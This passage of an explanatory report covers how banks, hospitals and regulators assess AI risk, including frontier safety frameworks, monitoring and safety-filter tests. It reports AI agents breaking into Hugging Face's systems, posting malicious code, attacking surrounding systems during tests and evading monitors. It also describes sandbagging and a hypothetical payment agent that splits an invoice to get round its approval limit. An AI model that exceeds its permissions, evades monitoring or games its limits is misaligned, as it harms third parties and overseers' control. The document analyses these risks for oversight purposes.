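Two banks that buy AI tools from different companies may still depend on the same foundation model, and two different models may run in the same cloud data centres. An assessor has to trace each product to its model and cloud region before concluding that a backup is independent.

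Cloud outages have already shown that one failure can affect many firms, even when no AI model is at fault. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that a cloud failure in October 2025 affected many financial firms. The Bank of England pointed to more recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft, and expects growing use of AI to deepen firms' dependence on such providers. From 18 March 2027, UK firms will have to report their important suppliers in a common format, so that the authorities can see where many firms rely on one company.

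Britain also has a regime for **critical third parties**, suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The Treasury chooses the companies, usually on the regulators' recommendation. In July 2026 it designated the first four, the relevant arms of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). It added five more on 17 November. EU regulators had named 19 companies under a similar law a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025).

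According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, regulators oversee only the resilience of the services that designated companies provide to UK financial firms. Designation doesn't mean that a regulator has approved a company's products. This oversight suits a cloud outage well, but is less suited to a model that stays online and gives every bank the same wrong answer. The Financial Policy Committee accepts that the regime would only partly address some of the risks from frontier AI, and the authorities are still assessing the system-wide risks that AI providers pose.

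### Cheaper cyberattacks

AI can also cause a shared failure at banks and hospitals that don't use it, by making attacks cheaper. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 to prepare, has a 5% chance of success and would bring in $1 million. The expected proceeds are $50,000, less than the cost, so a criminal interested only in money wouldn't try it. If AI cuts the cost to $10,000, the attack becomes worth trying, and worth repeating against every bank or hospital whose software has the same flaw.

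The Bank of England collected evidence of such a change in July. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve a problem that takes a human expert around 12 hours. Defenders benefit from the same abilities, although an attacker needs only one flaw that they have missed. Mozilla, for example, used AI to help fix 423 bugs in Firefox in a month, about twenty times its normal rate.

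The institute's tests had no active defenders, so they didn't show that a model could reliably break into a well-protected bank unnoticed. The Bank advised firms not to count on that limit lasting. By November, the Committee was reporting further gains, notably in agents and in **open-weight models**, which anyone can download and run. Attackers can remove these models' safeguards more easily.

Faster repairs can also cause more outages. If one software update in 500 causes an outage, a bank that installs 100 updates a month has an outage about every five months, and a bank that installs 1,000 has about two a month. In the July report, operational strain therefore increases even in the best of the three scenarios, in which defenders stay ahead of attackers.

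In the second scenario, large banks protect themselves well, but an attack on a smaller supplier, widely used software or a telecoms network disrupts many firms at once. In the worst scenario, AI improves rapidly, attackers obtain it quickly and the backlog of unrepaired flaws grows, so similar attacks succeed at several firms together. Suppliers can't help all their customers at the same time, and disruption spreads through payments and trading. The Bank attached no probabilities to these scenarios, which is sensible given how little is known about them.

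Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, raised the same concern with the G20 finance ministers in August as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes his warning that AI could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". Phoebe Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey called this the most immediate AI concern for the global financial system and said many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

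Bailey asked financial firms to prepare to recover from attacks, and also called on authorities to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment" (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Developers decide whether to release a model well before any bank chooses a product, so their tests for dangerous cyber capability matter to bank supervisors, even though supervisors have no power to require those tests.

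### Testing the whole system

Supervisors use a **stress test** to assess whether a bank could survive a hypothetical shock. Usually, the authorities describe a severe recession, each bank estimates its losses, and supervisors check whether it would have enough capital left. In an AI version, the authorities could describe a technical failure instead.

In a hypothetical case, six banks each make 5 million payments a day and screen them for fraud with the same outside model. The model starts to block nearly all payments. Each bank has a contract to switch to the same backup service, which can handle 10 million payments a day. Each bank passes a test of this switch when tested alone. If all six switch at once, the service receives 30 million payments a day and can't process 20 million of them.

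An assessor can find this problem only by examining the recovery plans together. The Bank of England is doing something similar for payments and government bond markets. It is working with industry to identify the minimum activities that must continue and to check whether existing workarounds could collectively sustain them. It also intends to set up a Systemic Resilience Council with senior industry representatives.

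In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee said in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were exposing the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm by taking a wait-and-see approach, according to Lewis Silkin's *Treasury Select Committee says that current approach to AI in financial services* (2026). The MPs wanted AI-specific stress tests, as BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reports. They also told the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year.

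Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject Treasury Committee's claims on wait and see approach* (2026) reports that all three bodies rejected the description. The Bank's reply was the most detailed. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) pointed to the Bank's 2023 principles for managing model risk, its repeated surveys of firms, and the herding simulations. Breeden agreed that stress tests and scenarios were valuable and said the Bank was building AI into its cyber and operational tests, but didn't promise a separate AI stress test.

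Both sides had a case. The Bank had studied the subject for years, and a badly designed stress test can create false confidence. But authorities can study a risk and still wait to act on it. The regulators published final rules for critical third parties in November 2024, but the Treasury still hadn't designated any companies when Breeden replied to the MPs on 1 April 2026. The first designations came three months later.

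Breeden's own position also changed. At the end of June, the deputy governor signalled for the first time that agents might need AI-specific rules, Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," Breeden said, adding that a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic. This is hard to reconcile with the confidence in existing rules that the authorities expressed in April.

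International work has concentrated more on individual firms. In 2024 the FSB identified dependence on suppliers, similar trading behaviour, cyberattacks and poor model governance as the main dangers. Its more recent guidance, described in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), lists twelve practices for responsible adoption in areas such as management oversight, testing and incident management. A firm could follow good practice in all these areas and still share a supplier with every competitor.

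The November 2026 edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* covers both the risk that AI systems fail or are misused and the risk from money invested in AI companies. An assessor should keep the two separate. AI companies' shares fell sharply after the US midterm elections, and the largest cloud companies were set to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. A pension fund that uses no AI could lose heavily if those investments went bad, and validating models would not reveal that risk.

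### Change Healthcare and the missing committee

The clearest example of dependence on one supplier comes from health care, though it was a cyberattack, not an AI failure. Change Healthcare, part of the US company UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year. In February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to get into the company's systems through a remote-access system that didn't require a second form of identification, then locked its files.

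UnitedHealth disconnected the affected systems to contain the attack. Pharmacies across the country could no longer check what patients' insurance covered, and even hospitals with excellent security of their own could not send bills. When the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment.

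Hospitals could come to depend on AI in the same way. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. Suppose twenty hospitals in a region adopt the tool and reduce their staff to match. If it fails at one hospital, radiologists elsewhere can help. If it fails at all twenty, the region has staff to read only 56 of every 100 mammograms by the old method, even if each hospital's local validation was perfect.

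A shared failure can also be slow, as with the Epic sepsis tool. No outage or similar event alerted the hospitals that used it.

Neither Britain nor the United States has a close equivalent of the Financial Policy Committee for health care. The FDA and the MHRA mostly assess products one at a time. The US health department's emergency preparedness office also coordinates the sector's response to cyberattacks, and NHS England plans for disruption across English hospitals. The FDA's work on drug shortages may be the closest in method, because it tracks whether a problem at one manufacturer could leave the whole country short of a drug. None of these bodies is responsible for regularly publishing an assessment of which AI models hospitals share and what would happen if one failed.

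A health version could differ from the Bank's, because hospitals don't face runs and a patient with sepsis can't wait while a committee examines the system. It could begin with a register of the foundation models and cloud services that clinical tools depend on, followed by an exercise in which a region's hospitals lose access to one of them for three days. Part of the obstacle is authority. US hospitals answer to many regulators and insurers, and somebody would need the power to make suppliers take part.

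### What this changes in the dispute

The Financial Policy Committee plans for severe events that have never happened, and uses scenarios where it has no failure rates. Its November record discusses the danger that agents' actions will diverge from what their developers and users intended. The Committee also wants specialist bodies such as the AI Security Institute to test models rigorously. A bank supervisor can therefore take tail risk seriously without believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction. People who put catastrophe first sometimes treat sector regulation as a method for frequent, countable harms, which is fair to much device regulation but not to the Committee.

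This also weakens one argument for the sector framing. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a reliable probability for an unprecedented disaster, but financial authorities plan for such disasters anyway. They ask what would have to keep working and how quickly firms could restore it. Much of this planning builds the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

The tail risk the Committee considers is still much narrower than the risks in the catastrophic framing. The Committee is concerned with the collapse of financial services, and it wants a system that can contain disruption and recover, accepting that some harm will occur. A bank can rebuild its computers from clean backups if it still has staff, electricity and a working telephone network. There is no comparable recovery plan for a pandemic that has killed millions of people, and a bank supervisor has neither the expertise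 nor the legal power to find out whether a model could help someone start one.

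## Assessing a general-purpose model for catastrophic risk

The developer of a foundation model does most of the testing for catastrophic risk, usually under its own frontier safety framework. An assessor who relies on the result needs to know how the developer reached it and how much harm the developer counts as "catastrophic".

### How much harm counts as catastrophic

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets one of the lowest thresholds. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The table compares this with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Chin's research definition, and xAI's threshold for misuse. The xAI figures come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier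 Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

| | People | Money or other harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI ("severe harm") | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Chin | Several million deaths | Severe disruption of the global order |
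| Anthropic | No general figure; for new biological or chemical weapons, harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Existential threats or destabilised global systems |

Chin's threshold is tens of thousands of times higher than California's. An attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic in California but would be too small to meet OpenAI's definition. Anthropic expressly doesn't adopt the legal definition in its main policy and covers SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document in May to show how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code for general-purpose models. A supplier's statement that a model poses "no catastrophic risk" therefore means little unless the supplier says which definition it used.

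An ordinary hospital failure can reach the casualty threshold in California's SB 53. If a faulty update to the prescribing tool gave 60 patients toxic doses in one afternoon, the injuries would exceed the threshold of 50. But the law also requires that the model did one of three things: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it. A dosing error is none of these, but a payment agent that escaped its user's control and lost a bank more than $1 billion might well qualify.

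SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers an incentive to promise less in their frameworks.

### The steps of one framework

OpenAI's framework is a good example because the company used it in September 2026 to decide whether to release a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because the company's models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds.

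The first step is to choose which dangers to track, and OpenAI uses five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. The harm must meet the severity threshold in the table, be something nobody could have caused at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

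Five others are "research categories", which OpenAI studies without applying the full process. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, the ability to undermine safeguards, and **sandbagging**, which means performing worse on a test than in real use. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm.

The requirement that a danger be measurable is the most questionable of the five criteria, since lacking a good test for a danger doesn't make it smaller. The last criterion also leaves out most harm that builds up slowly, including much of what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk.

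For each area it tracks, OpenAI then writes a **threat model**, an account of how the capability could lead to severe harm. Some threat models involve a malicious user and others a misaligned model that causes the harm itself. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, approves them. From these accounts OpenAI derives two **capability thresholds** for each area:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
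| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or attacks such targets in new ways when given only a broad goal |
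| AI research | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model and, in the first two areas, put safeguards in place before release | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

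"Meaningful help" leaves a lot of room for judgement. Suppose one novice in 1,000 would succeed without the model and three in 1,000 with it. The model has tripled the success rate, but 997 of the 1,000 still fail. The framework doesn't specify whether this increase crosses the High threshold.

OpenAI then runs automated tests with cutoff scores set in advance, and may add slower studies such as laboratory work or attempts by experts to misuse the model. It tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The maker of a medical device such as the prescribing tool tests the product that doctors will use, whereas OpenAI has to estimate what an attacker could do with the model after defeating its restrictions. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, based on the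 test results and its own judgement.

Scores can depend on judgement. In June, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, on software tasks and found that the measurement depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account.

If a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI writes a report that lists the safeguards against each route to severe harm, describes how well they work and assesses the remaining risk. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" that risk, but OpenAI does not define the phrase numerically.

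We can't get that number from a safeguard's success rate alone. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks in one set of tests, while Sol refused 59%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made five attempts would succeed at least once 36% of the time with Astra and 93% of the time with Sol. Even with Astra's clear improvement, OpenAI still needs the other safeguards it describes, such as monitoring and tighter limits on suspicious accounts.

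Those layers can create hazards in a hospital or bank. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks by agents. If a bank's agent stops halfway through a batch of payments, the bank has to know which payments went through. The bank should test for this before launch, even if the check is justified.

### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to release a model, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Bank supervisors would ask whether this amounts to effective challenge, since the advisers and the decision-makers both work for the company that wants to sell the model. One test is whether the process ever delays a product, as it did with Astra.

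On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was its first Critical model but that the safeguards were sufficient, and it released the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

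The order of events is less reassuring. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, had pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified its safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but instead it was strengthening Astra's safeguards in the same weeks in which it was working out whether they were good enough. A hospital would have the same problem if it chose its error limit while looking at a tool's results. The delays were costly, but an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would have accepted weaker safeguards if those were all it could build in time.

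### Multiplying uncertain steps

A threat model is a form of **risk-pathway modelling**, which traces the steps from a hazard to harm. Chin uses the method to map these steps and find places to intervene, but does not try to quantify the risk, which is difficult to do.

Suppose that an attack that kills 10 million people requires four things to happen in the same year. The figures are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

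- A capable group decides to try (10%).
- A model gives the group decisive help despite its safeguards (10%).
- The group produces a working weapon (20%).
- The release kills 10 million people (10%).

The product is 0.0002, or one chance in 5,000 a year. If each of the four estimates could be three times too high or too low, the product could be off by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, in either direction. The yearly chance could then be anywhere from 1 in 405,000 to 1 in 62, a 6,561-fold range.

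The factor of 81 is the extreme case, in which all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and a range with roughly the same confidence as the original ones is a factor of nine either way (3 to the power of √4), or between 1 in 45,000 and 1 in 556. But an expert who underestimates how much a model helps with one step will probably underestimate it with others, so the right range probably lies between these two. In the earlier comparison with better clinical checks, controls that cut the risk by 1% broke even at a yearly chance of 0.2% (1 in 500), which is inside the wider range and just outside the narrower one.

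A pathway is more useful for comparing safeguards. Halving the probability of any one step halves the product of all four, even if the other three estimates are badly wrong. But this doesn't hold if attackers can get around the improvement. If one developer makes its model refuse more reliably and attackers switch to another company's model, their chance of getting decisive help may hardly fall. The analysis also covers only the pathways that somebody thought of, and a low estimate for one doesn't show that the others are unlikely.

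### What independent reviews found

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%.

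Nine of the twelve companies tracked two to four risk domains, and most didn't explain why they left others out. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk but didn't show how the excluded risks didn't meet them. Cohere said it left out risks such as self-replicating AI because it considered the research on them too immature. None of the companies committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

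Stelling and colleagues also found that no company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, or set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of harmful requests that may succeed. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who are standard at banks.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They assessed what companies had written, so the scores depend on how detailed a company's document was rather than how careful the company was. Several criteria also required judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. These are reasons to be cautious about the ranking, but they don't explain why all twelve companies left the same gaps.

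The results are partly out of date because Stelling and colleagues assessed a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic completely rewrote in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

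That argument may be right, but it makes Anthropic's conduct depend partly on its competitors. A related clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company relax a safeguard if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk and remain more protective than the competitor. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could let standards fall across the industry.

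Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the decision, but the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if comparisons with competitors are a major factor. Anthropic limited its first report to a few especially prominent catastrophic risks, so an assessor can't treat it as a complete survey of the risks.

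### From predictions to incidents

Two incidents in 2026 affected real third parties. In one, a Claude agent posted malicious code to a software project during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. In the other, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

After the second incident, OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admits that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other work in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being checked. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected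 to pause the work. The whole process could therefore take an hour, which is longer than Knight Capital's software took to do its damage. For Astra, OpenAI added monitors that can stop suspicious activity automatically.

OpenAI also built a test based on the incident. It gave models very hard tasks and checked whether they tried to attack surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that the behaviour has disappeared, because even 100 tests without an attempt would be consistent with a true rate of about 3%.

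However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it has more control over what its written reasoning reveals. Astra sometimes avoided detection when testers told it to. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often overall. But a developer that relies on monitoring to confirm good behaviour has weaker evidence when monitoring gets worse.

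Assessors now have direct evidence, rather than speculation, that models can find and exploit serious flaws in software, and that agents sometimes act against outsiders without permission. Neither incident caused anything close to a catastrophe, and they don't show how often such behaviour would lead to one. The evidence is much better for the early steps of the pathway than for the last.

### Outside assessors

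The Hugging Face incident also exposed a weakness in how outsiders test models. Outside testers have often received the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing couldn't have caught the incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the argument is sound, because examining a model after training can't prevent a failure during training.

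In September 2026, several frontier developers committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's first agreements followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

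NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement fell short of the pledge. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is a useful protection because readers can learn what it couldn't examine. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the exercise could amount to little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect decisions. An assessor at a hospital or bank should therefore look for a decision that changed because of an outside finding, much as a bank examiner looks for a model that validators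 delayed.

### Thresholds without probabilities

The main objection to frontier safety frameworks is that their thresholds are judgements with no probabilities attached. A bank can compare the defaults its loan model predicted with those that occurred, but nobody can check in the same way whether "High" was the right level at which to require safeguards, or whether the remaining risk was small enough. Developers accept part of this criticism. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

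Defenders of catastrophic-risk framings reply that assessors cannot wait for data on how often an event occurs when it must not happen even once. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000, an assessor would need about 3,000 years without one, with the technology unchanged throughout. OpenAI likewise notes in its framework that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

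The reply justifies acting before frequency data exist, but not failing to state a limit on risk. US nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, although such accidents are far too rare to confirm it directly. Engineers estimate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which they can test. AI developers can measure some equivalents, such as how often a safeguard fails or a monitor misses an attack. But they have no comparable data on how many people would attempt an attack or how a misaligned model would behave outside a test.

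A developer could still publish the yearly chance of severe harm that it would accept, its estimate for each step and the range around that estimate. The final figure, with uncertainty of up to 81-fold, couldn't prove that a model was safe, but outsiders could see which assumption the decision depended on and whether the developer had changed it for the next model.

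## Comparing what the assessments miss and dividing the work

Even if a hospital tests a product properly and the developer tests the underlying model properly, both can still miss a serious fault. A hypothetical foundation model, Model M, shows where this could happen.

A hospital uses a tool built on Model M to draft the list of medicines that each patient takes home. The tool compares what the patient took before admission with what the ward prescribed, and a pharmacist approves the draft. A bank uses an agent built on the same model to pay invoices for its business customers. The agent can release payments of up to £10,000 by itself, and a person has to approve anything larger.

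### One model, two kinds of assessment

The hospital's assessors run the tool on 3,000 past discharges and find serious errors in 30 drafts, or 1%. If the pharmacist catches 80% of such errors, a hospital with 30,000 discharges a year will send 60 patients home with a seriously wrong list. When the assessors split the results by group, they find serious errors in 9 of the 150 drafts for patients who needed an interpreter. That 6% error rate is about eight times the rate for everyone else.

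The bank's assessors run the agent on last year's invoices, and it does well. In a trial on live systems, they find a fault that a test of the model alone would have missed. The bank's invoice software resends an invoice whenever the connection drops, and the agent pays it again. If the agent makes 40,000 payments a month, averaging £900, and one in 2,000 is a duplicate, the bank overpays £18,000 a month.

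The developer tests Model M under its own frontier safety framework, finds that the model gives useful help with attacks on software, and adds safeguards before release. Neither the hospital nor the bank would have found this capability, because neither had reason to ask its product about hacking.

| What goes wrong | Sector assessment | Catastrophic assessment | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biased outcomes:** more wrong lists for patients who need an interpreter | Finds it if assessors split the results by group | Misses it | The pattern appears only in patients' records, and the harm is far below a catastrophic threshold |
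| **Workflow errors:** the agent pays a resent invoice twice | Finds it on live systems, misses it on old invoices | Misses it | The fault lies between two pieces of software, and the developer tests only one |
| **Silent model updates:** a new version leaves more drugs off the list | Misses it unless the hospital reruns a fixed set of cases | May test the new version, but only for dangerous capabilities | The hospital doesn't know the model has changed, and the developer doesn't know what matters on a ward |
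| **Shared failure:** the model gives every customer bad output on the same day | Finds one customer's share of the damage | Usually misses it | The developer measures what the model can do, not how its customers would cope without it |
| **Misuse outside any intended use:** a criminal uses the model to attack the hospital's network | Misses the capability, though security tests may find the network's weaknesses | Finds the capability, but may ignore small frauds | The attacker never touches the hospital's product |
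| **Loss of human direction:** the agent gets round its payment limit | Finds it only if a test gives the agent a reason to try | May find the tendency, but with other tools and permissions | The behaviour depends on both the model and what the bank lets it do |

The last row is the hardest to assess. Suppose the agent receives an invoice for £45,000 and, instead of asking for approval, splits it into five payments of £9,000. If every invoice in the bank's test was below £10,000, the agent never had a reason to do this. The developer may have noticed that Model M gets round obstacles, but £45,000 paid to a genuine supplier is trivial under a frontier safety framework. Someone who saw both results would be much more worried, because the bank has given a model with that tendency the power to move money.

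Both assessments would normally miss two of these faults, silent model updates and shared failure. A hospital can catch a silent update by rerunning a fixed set of cases, but it can't find a shared failure by testing its own product. As the earlier example of ten banks showed, relying on one supplier can make a simultaneous failure far more likely without changing any single bank's results.

An invented case can show where gaps might be, but not how often real assessments have them. There is some evidence of how often they do, but it is much better for one side of the table than the other.

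### General safety filters in a financial setting

Bloomberg, which sells data and software to financial firms, ran the most direct test of whether general methods miss sector harms. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined **guardrails**, filters that flag unsafe content going into or coming out of an AI system. Developers usually design these filters for the general public, to catch content such as violence, hate speech and criminal planning.

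The researchers first listed the kinds of content that could get an investment firm into trouble. Some would look harmless to most people. For example, "Should I buy SPY today?" is an ordinary question about a popular fund, but a firm that answers it may be giving regulated financial advice. The list also included leaks of confidential information and suggestions for manipulating a market.

People with backgrounds in finance, security and AI engineering then tried to get several financial question-answering systems to break these rules. This produced 10,400 inputs, of which annotators labelled 5,898 unsafe. Gehrmann and colleagues ran four publicly available filters on them, first with the filters' standard instructions and then with instructions that described the financial categories. They also tested the filters on 649 ordinary business questions that no filter should block.

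| Filter | Unsafe inputs caught, standard | Ordinary questions blocked, standard | Unsafe inputs caught, expanded | Ordinary questions blocked, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 0.2% | 23% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 0.5% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 0% | 35% | 32.8% |

The best result, 35%, is of limited use because the filter also blocks many legitimate questions. Suppose a bank's staff ask an assistant 10,000 questions a day, of which 100 are unsafe. At these rates, ShieldGemma with expanded instructions would catch 35 of the unsafe questions but block about 3,250 legitimate ones, and staff would soon demand that the bank turn it off. Llama Guard 3 with its standard instructions would block only about 20 legitimate questions, but it would miss 78 unsafe ones. When the filters checked the systems' answers instead, none caught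 more than a quarter of the unsafe ones.

The filters did badly even on violence, weapons, self-harm and similar topics, which they were built to recognise. Llama Guard 3's developers had reported a score of 0.94 on their own test data, but it scored 0.34 on such topics in the financial data. The score combines missed cases with false alarms, and 1 is perfect. The two tests used somewhat different definitions, though Gehrmann and colleagues didn't think this explained most of the drop. Some of the other figures from the financial data are arguably unfair, since nobody built the filters to recognise investment advice.

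The study has narrower implications than its title suggests. It covers investment firms and capital markets, not consumer lending, and only 10 of the unsafe inputs involved discrimination, so it offers almost no evidence about biased loan decisions. The filters are also old by now, and newer ones may do better. The results show that general-purpose safety tools can fail in a specialised setting, so a bank would be unwise to substitute a developer's safety testing for its own. Most importantly, a content filter isn't a test for dangerous capabilities, so the results don't show that the developer's tests for weapons or loss of control work poorly.

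Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that their list, though designed by specialists for one sector, also omits the danger of many firms relying on the same model and failing together. They left it out because that danger doesn't appear in the content of any one conversation.

### Faults that begin in the model

Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment in the other direction, by giving hospital and bank assessors a model with a known hidden fault and counting how many find it. The case that sector methods miss faults in the underlying model therefore rests on incidents, what assessors can access, and expert opinion.

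The incidents are the strongest evidence that sector assessments miss some risks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test, and a Claude agent posted malicious code during a government evaluation. A perfect sector assessment could not have prevented either incident, because neither involved a medical device or banking product for a sector regulator to examine.

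Limited access to models is a more ordinary problem. Most of the British financial firms in the Bank of England's survey relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances, and the FDA's suggested master files would be voluntary. An assessor who can't examine the model can still measure its errors on the ward, but will find it much harder to detect behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances or less often during testing.

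Drawing on expert opinion, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that for risks such as dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and misalignment, action by the organisations that deploy AI would come too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. This is a plausible interpretation of what the experts told them, but the study didn't test any safeguards.

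### The survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the **Delphi method**, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. Experts who misunderstood a question or read a better argument can then change their answers without embarrassment. The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

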